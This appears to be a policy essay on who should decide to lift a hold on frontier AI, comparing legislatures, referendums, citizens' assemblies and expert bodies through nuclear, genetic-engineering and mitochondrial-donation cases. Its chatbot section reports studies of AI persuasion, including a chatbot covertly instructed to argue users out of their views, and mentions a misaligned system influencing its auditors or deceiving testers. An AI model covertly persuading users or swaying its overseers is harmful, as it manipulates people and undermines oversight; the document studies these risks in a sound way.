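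Judges might often return a verdict of "not shown" on alignment, given how Mazur's trials ended. That verdict would usually keep the hold in place, so critics could win just by raising doubts. To prevent that, judges should have to say what evidence is missing and whether anyone could get it, as Mazur suggested for his own panel of judges in the 1970s. If a year of tests could supply the evidence, the developer would know to run them. If no test could, another hearing won't help, and someone has to decide whether to take the risk without the evidence.

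## Legislatures and referendums as deciders

When experts can't fully measure a risk, democracies usually leave the decision to elected representatives and occasionally put it to a referendum. Parliaments and voters have both lifted bans and moratoriums on technologies, but never on a technology that might kill everyone.

Voters can remove legislators, which gives legislators a reason to care what voters want. But the threat of removal is weaker than usual at deterring a mistaken decision to resume. If resumption goes catastrophically wrong, there may be no next election, and if it goes wrong slowly, many of the members who voted for it may have retired before anyone notices. The threat is better at deterring legislators from keeping a pause in place too long, because patients and companies would complain at once.

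Bargaining is probably more useful. Suppose 40% of members want to resume, 35% want to wait, and 25% would resume only if companies admitted inspectors and helped pay to retrain workers. A bill that only ends the hold fails by 60 to 40. Adding the conditions would get it passed by 65 to 35, as long as the 40% who already want to resume accept them. Legislators can make that change by amending the bill. They can also write the inspections into law, fund them and reopen the question later.

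### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that produce its energy. Children inherit them from their mothers, and faulty ones can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. British law banned clinics from using the technique in treatment, but from 2008 it allowed ministers to lift the ban for serious mitochondrial disease through regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament.

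Ministers first waited for specialist advice. Panels convened by the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. They found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but wanted more experiments. In 2012 the regulator also consulted the public through workshops, a survey and an open questionnaire, and it later advised ministers that there was general support. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, published an ethical review, also in 2012. Its *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* reports that members of both Houses cited the review several times.

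MPs approved the mitochondrial donation regulations by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015. The Society of Biology's *Society supports vote to introduce mitochondrial DNA transfer* (2015) describes this as a free vote, meaning that parties didn't tell their members how to vote. Three weeks later, opponents in the House of Lords tried to block the regulations because of doubts about safety and compliance with European and domestic law. They lost by 280 to 48, according to UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015). Neither House could amend the regulations, so Parliament gave up its power to bargain in return for speed. The Lords voted only ten weeks after the government published the final draft.

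The regulations Parliament approved allowed two techniques only under licence, so approval alone didn't start any treatment. The regulator waited for a fourth scientific review before letting clinics apply in December 2016. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decides case by case which patients can be treated. By July 2025 the Newcastle team had reported eight births.

MPs therefore had to decide whether the treatment was acceptable if the regulator found it safe enough, without judging the laboratory work themselves. A legislature could handle a resumption in the same way, by permitting one more step in capability under licence. But a frontier model could endanger people who never asked for it, whereas the families who faced the risk in 2015 had asked for the treatment. The regulator in 2015 could also stop the treatment if the first children were ill, while an AI regulator might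 not have the chance to act after a first failure.

### Slow, lobbied and short of staff

Four years passed between the first British panel and the vote. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in the same length of time, AI models went from struggling to write a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time.

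The slowness of legislatures is a strong objection to relying on them to start a hold, or to regulate AI while it advances quickly. It is a much weaker objection to letting them end a hold, because an effective hold stops that advance. A slow decision then delays cures and gives anyone breaking the hold more time, but it doesn't let the technology develop faster than the law. Amodei himself says that legislation often moves slowly for good reasons, since governments have grave powers.

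A bigger danger is that the legislature never votes. Kornbluh (2026), a former US ambassador to the OECD, wants AI laws to set firm deadlines for the agencies that carry them out, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses one (*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). Congress did this for hazardous waste. With a hold, though, either default would reward stalling. People who wanted to resume would stall if a missed deadline ended the hold, and their opponents would stall if it extended the hold. A deadline for holding a vote is fairer to both sides. Congress has used such "fast-track" rules for trade agreements, guaranteeing a vote within a fixed time but forbidding amendments, so it too gave up bargaining in exchange for speed.

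Lobbying is harder to fix. A company that wants to resume only has to win over a majority of a few hundred legislators, most of whom need campaign money, while the people at risk are scattered and busy with other things. AI companies also far outspend the government. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

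Companies also help write the rules. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on model testing alongside Amodei's essay, and he promised substantial financial backing for it. The proposal would make the law stricter and may well be good. But a legislator who relies on a company's draft will find it hard to tell what the company left out.

Legislators could resist this better if they had more technical staff. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, in 1995. British MPs weren't experts on embryos either, but they could draw on the regulator's panels and the Nuffield review, and they had a long time to learn. ITV News' *Three-person babies result a 'vote of confidence'* (2015) reports that after the vote Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, praised the patients, scientists, doctors and ethicists who had worked for a decade to explain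 the research to politicians and the public. Wellcome, a medical charity, had helped to fund the research, so an opponent could fairly call some of this explaining lobbying, although Wellcome had no shares in the technique to sell.

### What a referendum adds and loses

A referendum gives a decision more direct public authority than any other procedure, because every voter has an equal vote on a risk that everyone shares. People on the losing side can't complain that their representative ignored them. A whole electorate is also much harder to lobby than a few hundred legislators.

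But voters can't amend the question on a ballot, so whoever writes it could decide the result. An electorate divided like the legislature in the earlier example would reject an unconditional resumption by 60 to 40 and accept a conditional one by 65 to 35.

### Three votes in Taiwan

Taiwan has voted three times on its plan to give up nuclear power. The Democratic Progressive Party, which took power in 2016, wanted to close each reactor when its 40-year licence expired. The last one, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025. The table uses figures from Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026); the latest results are preliminary.

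| Vote | What voters could approve | Same day as elections? | Yes votes, as a share of valid votes | Yes votes, as a share of the electorate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Repealing the legal deadline to close every reactor by 2025 | Yes | 59.5% | Over 25% | Passed |
| August 2025 | Operating Maanshan once the authorities confirmed that there were no safety concerns | No | 74% | 22% | Failed |
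| November 2026 | Using nuclear power and abolishing the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | Yes | 62% | 37% | Passed |

In August 2025, a pro-nuclear referendum proposal in Taiwan failed even though most people who voted supported it. To pass, a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and the yes votes must equal at least a quarter of the electorate. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* reports 4.34 million yes votes and 1.51 million no votes. A quarter of the electorate was just over 5 million, so the proposal fell about 664,000 votes short.

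The rule counted only yes votes, so opponents who expected the proposal to miss the threshold lost nothing by staying at home. This makes the 74% yes share hard to interpret. bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan’s vote to switch on nuclear power falls short* reports that the magistrate of the county around the plant took the abstentions as a rejection of nuclear energy, while an opposition leader took the yes share as a sign of growing acceptance.

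In November 2025, the opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, passed an amendment requiring referendums to be held on the same day as any national election due in the same period. This reversed a 2019 law that had separated them (Taipei Times, 2025). The next nuclear vote took place alongside local elections. Turnout rose from under 30% to nearly 63%, and the proposal passed easily.

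Higher turnout didn't mean more debate. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist, told the Associated Press that he had barely seen the issue during the campaign, and that the main opposition party wanted to use it to bring its supporters out for the local elections (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

The wording changed too. The 2025 question covered one plant and made its operation depend on a safety check. The 2026 question was whether people supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy", with no mention of safety. The law bars the same proposal from returning within two years, but this was a different question, and it went to voters after 15 months. President Lai Ching-te had objected in 2025 that nuclear safety was a scientific issue that a single referendum couldn't fully resolve. His objection applies better to the 2026 question, because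 the 2025 question had left safety to the authorities.

None of the three votes settled whether a reactor would run. Two months after the 2018 vote, the economics minister ruled out extensions and restarts, and the closures went ahead. The failed vote of 2025 did not rule out a restart either. The legislature had already allowed 20-year extensions to reactor licences, the state power company applied for one in March 2026, and the regulator finished reviewing the company's restart plan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The plant could reopen as soon as 2028.

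The cabinet still insists that a restart needs assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and "social consensus". If a 62% majority doesn't establish a social consensus, it is unclear what would. The Statement on Superintelligence's condition of "strong public buy-in" could lead to the same argument.

### A moratorium that expired in Switzerland

In September 1990, Swiss voters rejected a complete phase-out of nuclear power but accepted a ten-year moratorium on approving new plants. Voting on both proposals on the same day let them choose a middle course, so a referendum need not offer only all-or-nothing choices.

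The moratorium expired in 2000 after ten years, and no one had to find that reactors had become safer. In 2003, voters rejected a proposal for another ten years. The proposal would have changed the constitution, which requires a majority of the cantons (the Swiss states) as well as a majority of voters. The burden was therefore on those who wanted the halt to continue, whereas in Taiwan it was on those who wanted to restart.

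When the public is divided, that difference can determine the outcome. Suppose 60% of voters want to keep a hold on frontier AI, 40% want to end it, and any proposal needs a two-thirds majority. Neither side has two-thirds, so a hold that lasts until voters end it would continue, while one that expires unless voters renew it would end, even though most voters want to keep it.

Switzerland is due to vote in February 2027 on whether to lift its ban on new nuclear reactors. The country turned against new reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and voters approved a law banning them in 2017. In June 2026 parliament agreed to lift the ban, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Opponents of a new Swiss law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. This time they submitted more than 131,800, according to Le News' *Swiss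 parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). A simple majority of those who vote will decide, with no minimum turnout. Supporters of nuclear power had started a popular initiative, but SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen* reports that they have conditionally withdrawn it, so the vote will be on parliament's version.

The Swiss system lets parliament bargain over a text and lets voters reject the outcome. It also delays ordinary laws, which can't take effect while opponents are still collecting signatures for a referendum. Both features would suit a decision to end a capability hold, because that decision is so hard to undo.

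The comparison is weak on timing, though. Nobody built a new Swiss reactor after the moratorium expired. A nuclear power station takes years to license and build, so voters had time to change their minds, and they did after Fukushima. An AI company that already had the chips and ideas might start a new training run within days.

### Chatbots in the campaign

In a referendum on frontier AI, unlike one on nuclear power, many voters could ask the technology itself how to vote by consulting a chatbot, and the company that made it might stand to gain from the result. If the hold on development exists because people aren't sure that AI systems act as intended, a voter who trusts a chatbot's advice about ending the hold is already assuming that the chatbot acts as intended.

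AI systems are very good at changing minds when someone agrees to talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the human persuaders' effects with those of a neutral chat.

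| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, and cash bonuses gave them a reason to try hard. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them raised their score only to 9.7. In the fourth experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children as canvassers whose firm had previously raised funds for the charity.

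AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accuracy hardly mattered, because participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. Voters would probably find this harder in a referendum on alignment, where even specialists dispute the evidence.

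Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is less reassuring for a referendum than for most political purposes, because a referendum needs a majority on only one day. A campaign could concentrate its conversations in the final week, and companies could be training new models long before voters returned to their earlier opinions.

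A campaign would still have to get people to talk to its AI, whereas participants in the experiments had signed up to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

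Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. On that measure, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. (The first figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points.)

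Part of the gap arose because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. But people who had more of these conversations didn't change their minds more, so passing remarks may not be very persuasive. Participants who had the covert version also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

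These figures give a rough estimate for a referendum in which 45% of voters want to resume and 55% don't. The campaign to resume would have to convert slightly more than 5% of the electorate to win. If an open conversation converts 21% of opponents, the campaign would have to hold one with about a quarter of the electorate, all of them opponents, shortly before the vote, which would be a huge undertaking. Covert persuasion that converts 1% of opponents would gain only about half a point, even if every opponent used the chatbot. That gain couldn't have changed Taiwan's result in 2026, but it could decide a very close vote.

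A referendum on AI might give a chatbot more chances to persuade voters than basic income did. In late September 2026, elections and voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A vote on the future of chatbots would presumably come up more often, and voters who asked about it would be inviting a long answer. But people with firm opinions on a prominent issue are usually harder to move. The experiment also changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained a model to persuade might change more minds.

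Legislators can be influenced too. A company could give each member of Congress far more attention than it could give each voter, and Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that a misaligned system might try to influence the people who audit it. But a public hearing at least gives opponents a chance to answer, which they don't get when voters talk privately with chatbots.

Campaign rules could reduce the danger. Banning openly persuasive chatbots from companies with a stake in the result would address the larger effect. For the smaller effect, from covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, since the persuasion must show up in a chatbot's replies. An electoral commission could ask every major chatbot the same questions about the referendum each week and publish any changes in the answers. That would expose a company that altered its chatbot for the campaign,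 but not a bias the chatbot had from the start. To find that bias, the commission would need people from both sides to read the answers.

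## Citizens' assemblies as deciders

Few of the millions of people who vote in a referendum have time to read the evidence. A citizens' assembly gives a much smaller group that time. Organisers have run over 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide, according to DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes them. Most could only make recommendations.

### How an assembly works

The organisers first contact thousands of people at random. An open invitation would mainly attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* points out. Most people decline, and the volunteers may be older or better educated than everyone else. The organisers correct for this with stratified sampling, dividing the volunteers into groups by age, sex, region and so on, and drawing from each group in proportion to its share of the population. If 60% of the volunteers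 have degrees but only 40% of adults do, an assembly of 100 still gets 40 graduates. This can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as trust in scientists.

Members of a citizens' assembly read a briefing, hear and question specialists who disagree with each other, talk in small groups with a neutral moderator, and vote. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a variant called the deliberative poll, in which members fill in a private questionnaire before and after the discussions instead of writing joint recommendations, so researchers can measure how opinions change.

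A larger assembly is also more likely to vote as the informed public would. If 55% of the public would want to resume frontier AI development after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 101 people has a 16% chance of voting the other way, by the arithmetic of Condorcet's theorem. With 471 members, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to scrap two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. But builders had already done 28.8% of the work, at a cost of 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion). Moon suspended construction and left the decision to a panel of citizens. He promised to follow the result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

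Pollsters telephoned 20,006 people. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) reports that 5,047 were willing to take part, while Participedia, an online database of public participation, gives 5,981. The organising committee drew 500 of these volunteers, balanced by age, sex and initial opinion about the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end.

The members had a month to study. They received a 70-page book with two background chapters by the committee and a chapter of argument by each side. Half the copies printed the two sides' chapters in the opposite order. Nuclear experts checked the numbers in the book, but nobody checked the other claims. The members also had 11 video lectures, five from each side.

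The members then met for three days in October. In each of four sessions, they heard both sides and talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and then each group asked each side one question. The side questioned had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to rebut, and the first side had one more minute to reply.

About 130 members, more than a quarter, were undecided just before this meeting. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that only about 13 were undecided after it. *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) reports that most of the initially undecided members came to favour resuming construction. In the final vote, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to scrap them. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, so chance in the selection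 of members is unlikely to explain the result.

On the wider question of energy policy, though, 53.2% of the panel wanted less nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at its current level and only 9.7% wanted more. They rated safety as the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7. Isozaki infers that they thought the country couldn't switch to renewable energy quickly enough to do without the two reactors.

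Moon accepted both answers, restarting construction and saying the government wouldn't allow any new reactors. The plant's operator also let citizens observe the building work. Kim, in *Shinori Units 5 and 6 Citizen Observation Group Inauguration Ceremony*, reports that this monitoring had continued since 2018. Despite the panel's preference for less nuclear power, Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, dropped the phase-out after taking office in 2022 and backed new reactors. No law had bound either president to the panel's advice, and only the decision to restart construction, which was hard to reverse, survived the change of government.

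That is a worrying precedent for conditions on a resumption. An assembly might agree to one more increase in capability on the understanding that development stays slow afterwards, and a later government could keep that increase and let development speed up anyway.

### Genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species. Harvard University planned a laboratory with moderately strict containment for such experiments, and some of its biologists feared that a new organism might escape and cause disease. In July 1976 the Cambridge city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pause the riskier experiments for three months while lower-risk work continued, and it later extended the moratorium.

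The city manager appointed eight residents to a review board, including a structural engineer, a doctor, a nun who worked as a nurse, and the owner of a heating-oil business, who chaired it. None of the eight worked in the field. They met for about four months, visited laboratories and heard scientists from both sides. They also held a debate in which the scientists questioned each other, much as in a science court but with lay people judging.

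In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research, with more safeguards than the federal rules required. Those rules applied only to researchers with federal money, but the board wanted everyone in the city to follow them. It also asked for weakened bacteria in the moderately risky experiments, checks on whether organisms were surviving outside the laboratory, and a community representative on each institution's safety committee. The council turned the recommendations into law in February and banned the most dangerous class of experiments.

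The Cambridge case in some ways resembles a capability hold more than Shin-Kori does, because the danger was hypothetical and the specialists disagreed. The board showed that lay people can work through difficult technical testimony and attach sensible conditions to a restart. It was not a citizens' assembly, though, because an official chose its members, and eight people can't represent a city.

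Neither case shows that lay people would catch a mistake by the specialists. Most Korean nuclear engineers wanted to finish the reactors, and most molecular biologists thought the research was safe. Decades of experience have supported the biologists' view. A panel that trusted the majority of specialists would have reached much the same decision in both cases, perhaps with fewer conditions.

### Landemore's and Tang's proposals for AI

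Hélène Landemore, who thinks diverse lay groups can decide better than more able but less varied ones, has wanted assemblies to govern AI for some time. In 2023 Landemore, Sorota and Tang, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made the case for choosing citizens by lottery. She now doubts that there is time for a worldwide process held in person. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, proposes three tiers that would run at different speeds:

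1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly then ratifies, changes or replaces the text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

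Landemore acknowledges an obvious weakness in the chatbot consultation. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. If such a model summarised the world's answers, it might reduce their variety and skew them towards its own bias. She also accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy.

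Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, her constitution could not be enforced by any court, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. That might be enough to establish a principle, but it isn't enough to end a hold, because a company that wants to train a larger model needs to know on a given day whether it may.

The next month Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed a more specific role for an assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem taken from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others to stay. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown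 long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Some invented numbers show how much trust this takes. Say a shared slowdown is worth 2 to each company, racing is worth 1, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above 50%. With five rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its word, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each is only 85% likely, the chance falls to 44% and the company races, even though it would have preferred the shared slowdown.

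Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification, which embedded evaluators have begun to provide, and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. A global assembly might, because it would be independent of both companies and governments.

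A witness of this kind could be especially useful when a hold ends. If Beijing learned that an American company had begun a larger training run, it would need to know whether the company was cheating or the hold was over. An assembly that publicly announced the date and the new limit would remove that doubt.

But an assembly can help only if the race is a stag hunt. A government that values the lead more than shared safety would rather race even when it is sure that its rivals are holding back. It faces a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness will change its mind. The assembly would also depend on inspectors for its facts. China's government would have to let organisers recruit Chinese members freely and leave those members alone afterwards, which it may well not do.

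A global assembly is at least practical to run. In early 2026, 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories met by video twice a week for seven weeks to discuss food and climate (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* reports that the same permanent body planned to take up AI next. With 105 seats, each member represents about 78 million people, which gives the United States four seats and China 18.

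### What AI forums have decided so far

Companies and governments have already asked groups of people about AI, though no group has decided whether to halt or resume its development. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its forum, describes the company forums listed in the table. Tang describes the Taiwanese forum, in which 44 online groups of ten people each had to find something that all ten could accept. The Canadian recommendations come from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

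| Forum | Who took part | Subject | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Two smaller forums on generative AI, but no permanent body |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | A test model that was less biased in some areas; staff still wrote the official principles published in January 2026 |
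| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect public views on AI | Prototypes |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 440 people | Online fraud, including deepfake advertisements | A law that year made platforms verify their advertisers |
| Canadian assemblies on democratic expression | Citizens | Harm from online platforms | Advice to create a regulator and make algorithms more transparent |

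The Taiwanese forum, where a minister wanted the answer and a parliament could legislate, had the most effect. None of the companies had promised to follow the results. Anthropic's experiment is the most frustrating, because it worked quite well and the company then went back to writing the principles itself, with advice from some outside experts. The Centre's collection includes a warning that online consultations can produce plenty of engagement without real influence.

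A leader may not keep even a public promise to act on an assembly's conclusions. In France, President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Moon kept his promise about the reactors, but he only had to carry out a yes-or-no decision. An assembly on AI would have more power if the law that created the hold also specified what would happen after each possible vote.

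### Who writes the briefing and the question

Both sides complained that the Shin-Kori process was tilted against them. Some critics said that stopping construction beforehand put pressure on the members to scrap the reactors. In The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a journalist who wanted the reactors scrapped argues that the unfinished buildings put pressure on members to complete them. Industry speakers repeatedly cited the money already spent. That money couldn't be recovered, so it was no reason to continue, but members could fairly consider that finishing had become cheaper than starting afresh. Companies that had kept expensive chips idle during a hold on AI development could likewise cite their past spending to an assembly.

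The journalist also cites Ko Haksoo, a professor at Seoul National University, who objected to asking about the two reactors and about energy policy in the same questionnaire. People tend to avoid extremes, so the format may have encouraged them to give each side something. But finishing two reactors and building no more is also a reasonable policy, and it is hard to tell whether participants chose it on its merits or because of the format.

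The format of the evidence seems to have mattered too. A statistical analysis in *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* linked the television debates with moves towards scrapping the reactors and the expert debates with moves towards finishing them. Small-group discussion had the strongest link with changing sides. So an organiser might be able to get a particular result without lying, by adjusting the timetable.

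Deliberation doesn't always favour the industry. Japan held a deliberative poll in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Support for giving up nuclear power entirely rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants read the briefing, and to 46.7% after they met, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*.

Some proposals for AI would make the problem worse. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests a council of 100 representative citizens, who would choose three AI constitutions from a pool drawn partly from the frontier companies. AI experts in government and industry would compile the training materials. Members would learn about AI from the people whose plans they were judging, and they couldn't write their own option.

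Organisers can limit their own influence by letting each side write its own part of the briefing, as in Korea, and by letting members call extra witnesses and amend the question. A more expensive safeguard is to hold two assemblies at once with separate organisers. If 55% of informed people would vote to resume, two random panels of 471 would reach opposite majorities by chance only about 3% of the time, so a disagreement would strongly suggest that the organisers had influenced the result.

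### Why people who weren't chosen should accept the result

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that members of an assembly resemble the public when they arrive, but no longer do once the evidence has changed their minds. The assembly adds little if they end up agreeing with public opinion. If they disagree, everyone else has to accept a conclusion they don't share from people they didn't choose and can't remove, which Lafont calls blind deference.

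People of the same age and region can want very different things, which weakens the argument that a woman of 60 from Busan can trust the Korean panel because women of 60 from Busan heard the evidence on her behalf. About 280 members voted to finish the reactors and about 191 to scrap them, and she can't know which group she would have joined. Moon thanked the organising committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people", according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, and asked those who had supported his original pledge to accept the outcome. They had voted for a president who promised to cancel the reactors, and it isn't obvious why the votes of 280 strangers should outweigh theirs.

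A lottery's boundaries can also exclude people who bear the risk. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the Shin-Kori process for paying too little attention to people living near the plant. A later Korean panel on expanding nuclear waste storage was instead entirely local. Asia Economy's *Review Committee* reports that all 145 members came from one city, Gyeongju, and that 81.4% approved the expansion. Civic groups in neighbouring Ulsan boycotted the process. A lottery on frontier AI limited to Americans would exclude far more of the people at risk.

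Lafont's objection is persuasive against giving an assembly the last word, but less so against giving it a role. She would use assemblies to inform and challenge the public instead of replacing it. Ireland came close to this with abortion. In 2017, 64% of a citizens' assembly favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons, and a year later 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Nobody had to defer to the assembly, because everyone could vote. The Korean organisers also put debates on national television, so that people at home could hear much of the same argument.

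The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that researchers pay too much attention to such temporary groups and too little to the lasting publics on which democracy depends. An assembly that ends a hold will have dissolved by the time anyone learns whether its decision was right. A permanent body has to be responsible for monitoring the results and for stopping development again if necessary.

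### Speed and secret evidence

Assemblies are slower than officials but not especially slow. The Korean process took about three months and the Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven, whereas Britain took four years to approve mitochondrial donation. As with legislatures, delay does less harm while a hold is working. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* even suggests that making room for deliberation may be an intentional way to slow things down enough to consider safety.

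Rushing also causes problems. The Koreans had an hour for discussion in groups of nine or ten, which left each person about six minutes to speak, less the time spent agreeing on the group's question. Many complained that this was too little. According to The Dissolve's article, the organisers turned down a proposal for a second meeting because of a ten-day national holiday. The suspension cost about 100 billion won (nearly $90 million) in all. Although that is a lot for a delay, it is modest for a decision about reactors that may run until 2082. A mistaken decision about frontier AI could cost far more, so a few extra weeks would be easy to justify.

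Secrecy is a harder problem, because nobody can expect hundreds of randomly chosen people to keep a company's methods or the results of weapons tests to themselves. A government could vet the members, but officials would then be removing people chosen by lottery, and they might first remove those who distrust the government.

It is probably better to rely on evaluators who are allowed to disclose redactions, and to let members refuse a case that rests mostly on hidden evidence. Members would still have to trust the evaluators. The Cambridge board had less need for such trust because the biologists described their experiments and argued about them in public.

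### Which questions to give an assembly

Xiyue's August 2026 essay, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. They are badly suited to investigating technical incidents, which takes specialist knowledge, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information. They can't respond to an emergency in time, but they can agree beforehand on what officials may do. Afterwards, they can review whether institutions behaved properly.

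This seems broadly right, and most of it applies to ending a hold. An assembly shouldn't try to work out from raw logs whether a model was deceiving its testers. It could choose the risk threshold, which people like Sam Altman now set. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.

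An assembly could set a limit on acceptable risk without its members agreeing on a single number. Each member could privately write down the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still resume, and the organisers could rank the answers from highest to lowest. With 101 members, the 51st answer is the largest risk that a majority would accept. If the law required two-thirds support, the organisers would use the 68th. Suppose the 51st answer is 0.5% and the 68th is 0.05%. If specialists estimated the risk at 0.2%, it would fall within the majority's limit but exceed the two-thirds limit.

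Most people have no feel for the difference between 0.5% and 0.05%, so members would need help with comparisons and a chance to revise their answers. Because of inductive risk, they couldn't avoid the technical argument completely, but they could check whether a second team's estimate also fell below the threshold.

An assembly would also be well suited to reviewing conduct. Before a hold ended, members could ask whether the developer had kept its promises to the evaluators and whether anyone had suppressed a dissenting report. The Korean and Cambridge panels both handled harder questions.

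## Expert bodies as deciders

An assembly that chose a risk threshold would still need specialists to judge whether the risk from the next step in capability fell below it. Some people would let the specialists make the whole decision. The type of body they sit on then matters a lot, because scientists who police themselves have very different powers from a regulator that can refuse a licence.

| Kind of body | Example outside AI | What it could do about a hold | Who could overrule it |
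|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists regulating themselves | Flu researchers who paused their own work in 2012 | Agree to stop, and later agree to restart | Any member who breaks ranks, or a government that legislates |
| Advisory board | The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Examine the evidence and make a recommendation | The officials it advises |
| Independent regulator with legal power | Britain's fertility regulator | Grant or refuse a licence for each step | Courts, if it breaks the law, and the legislature, by changing the law |

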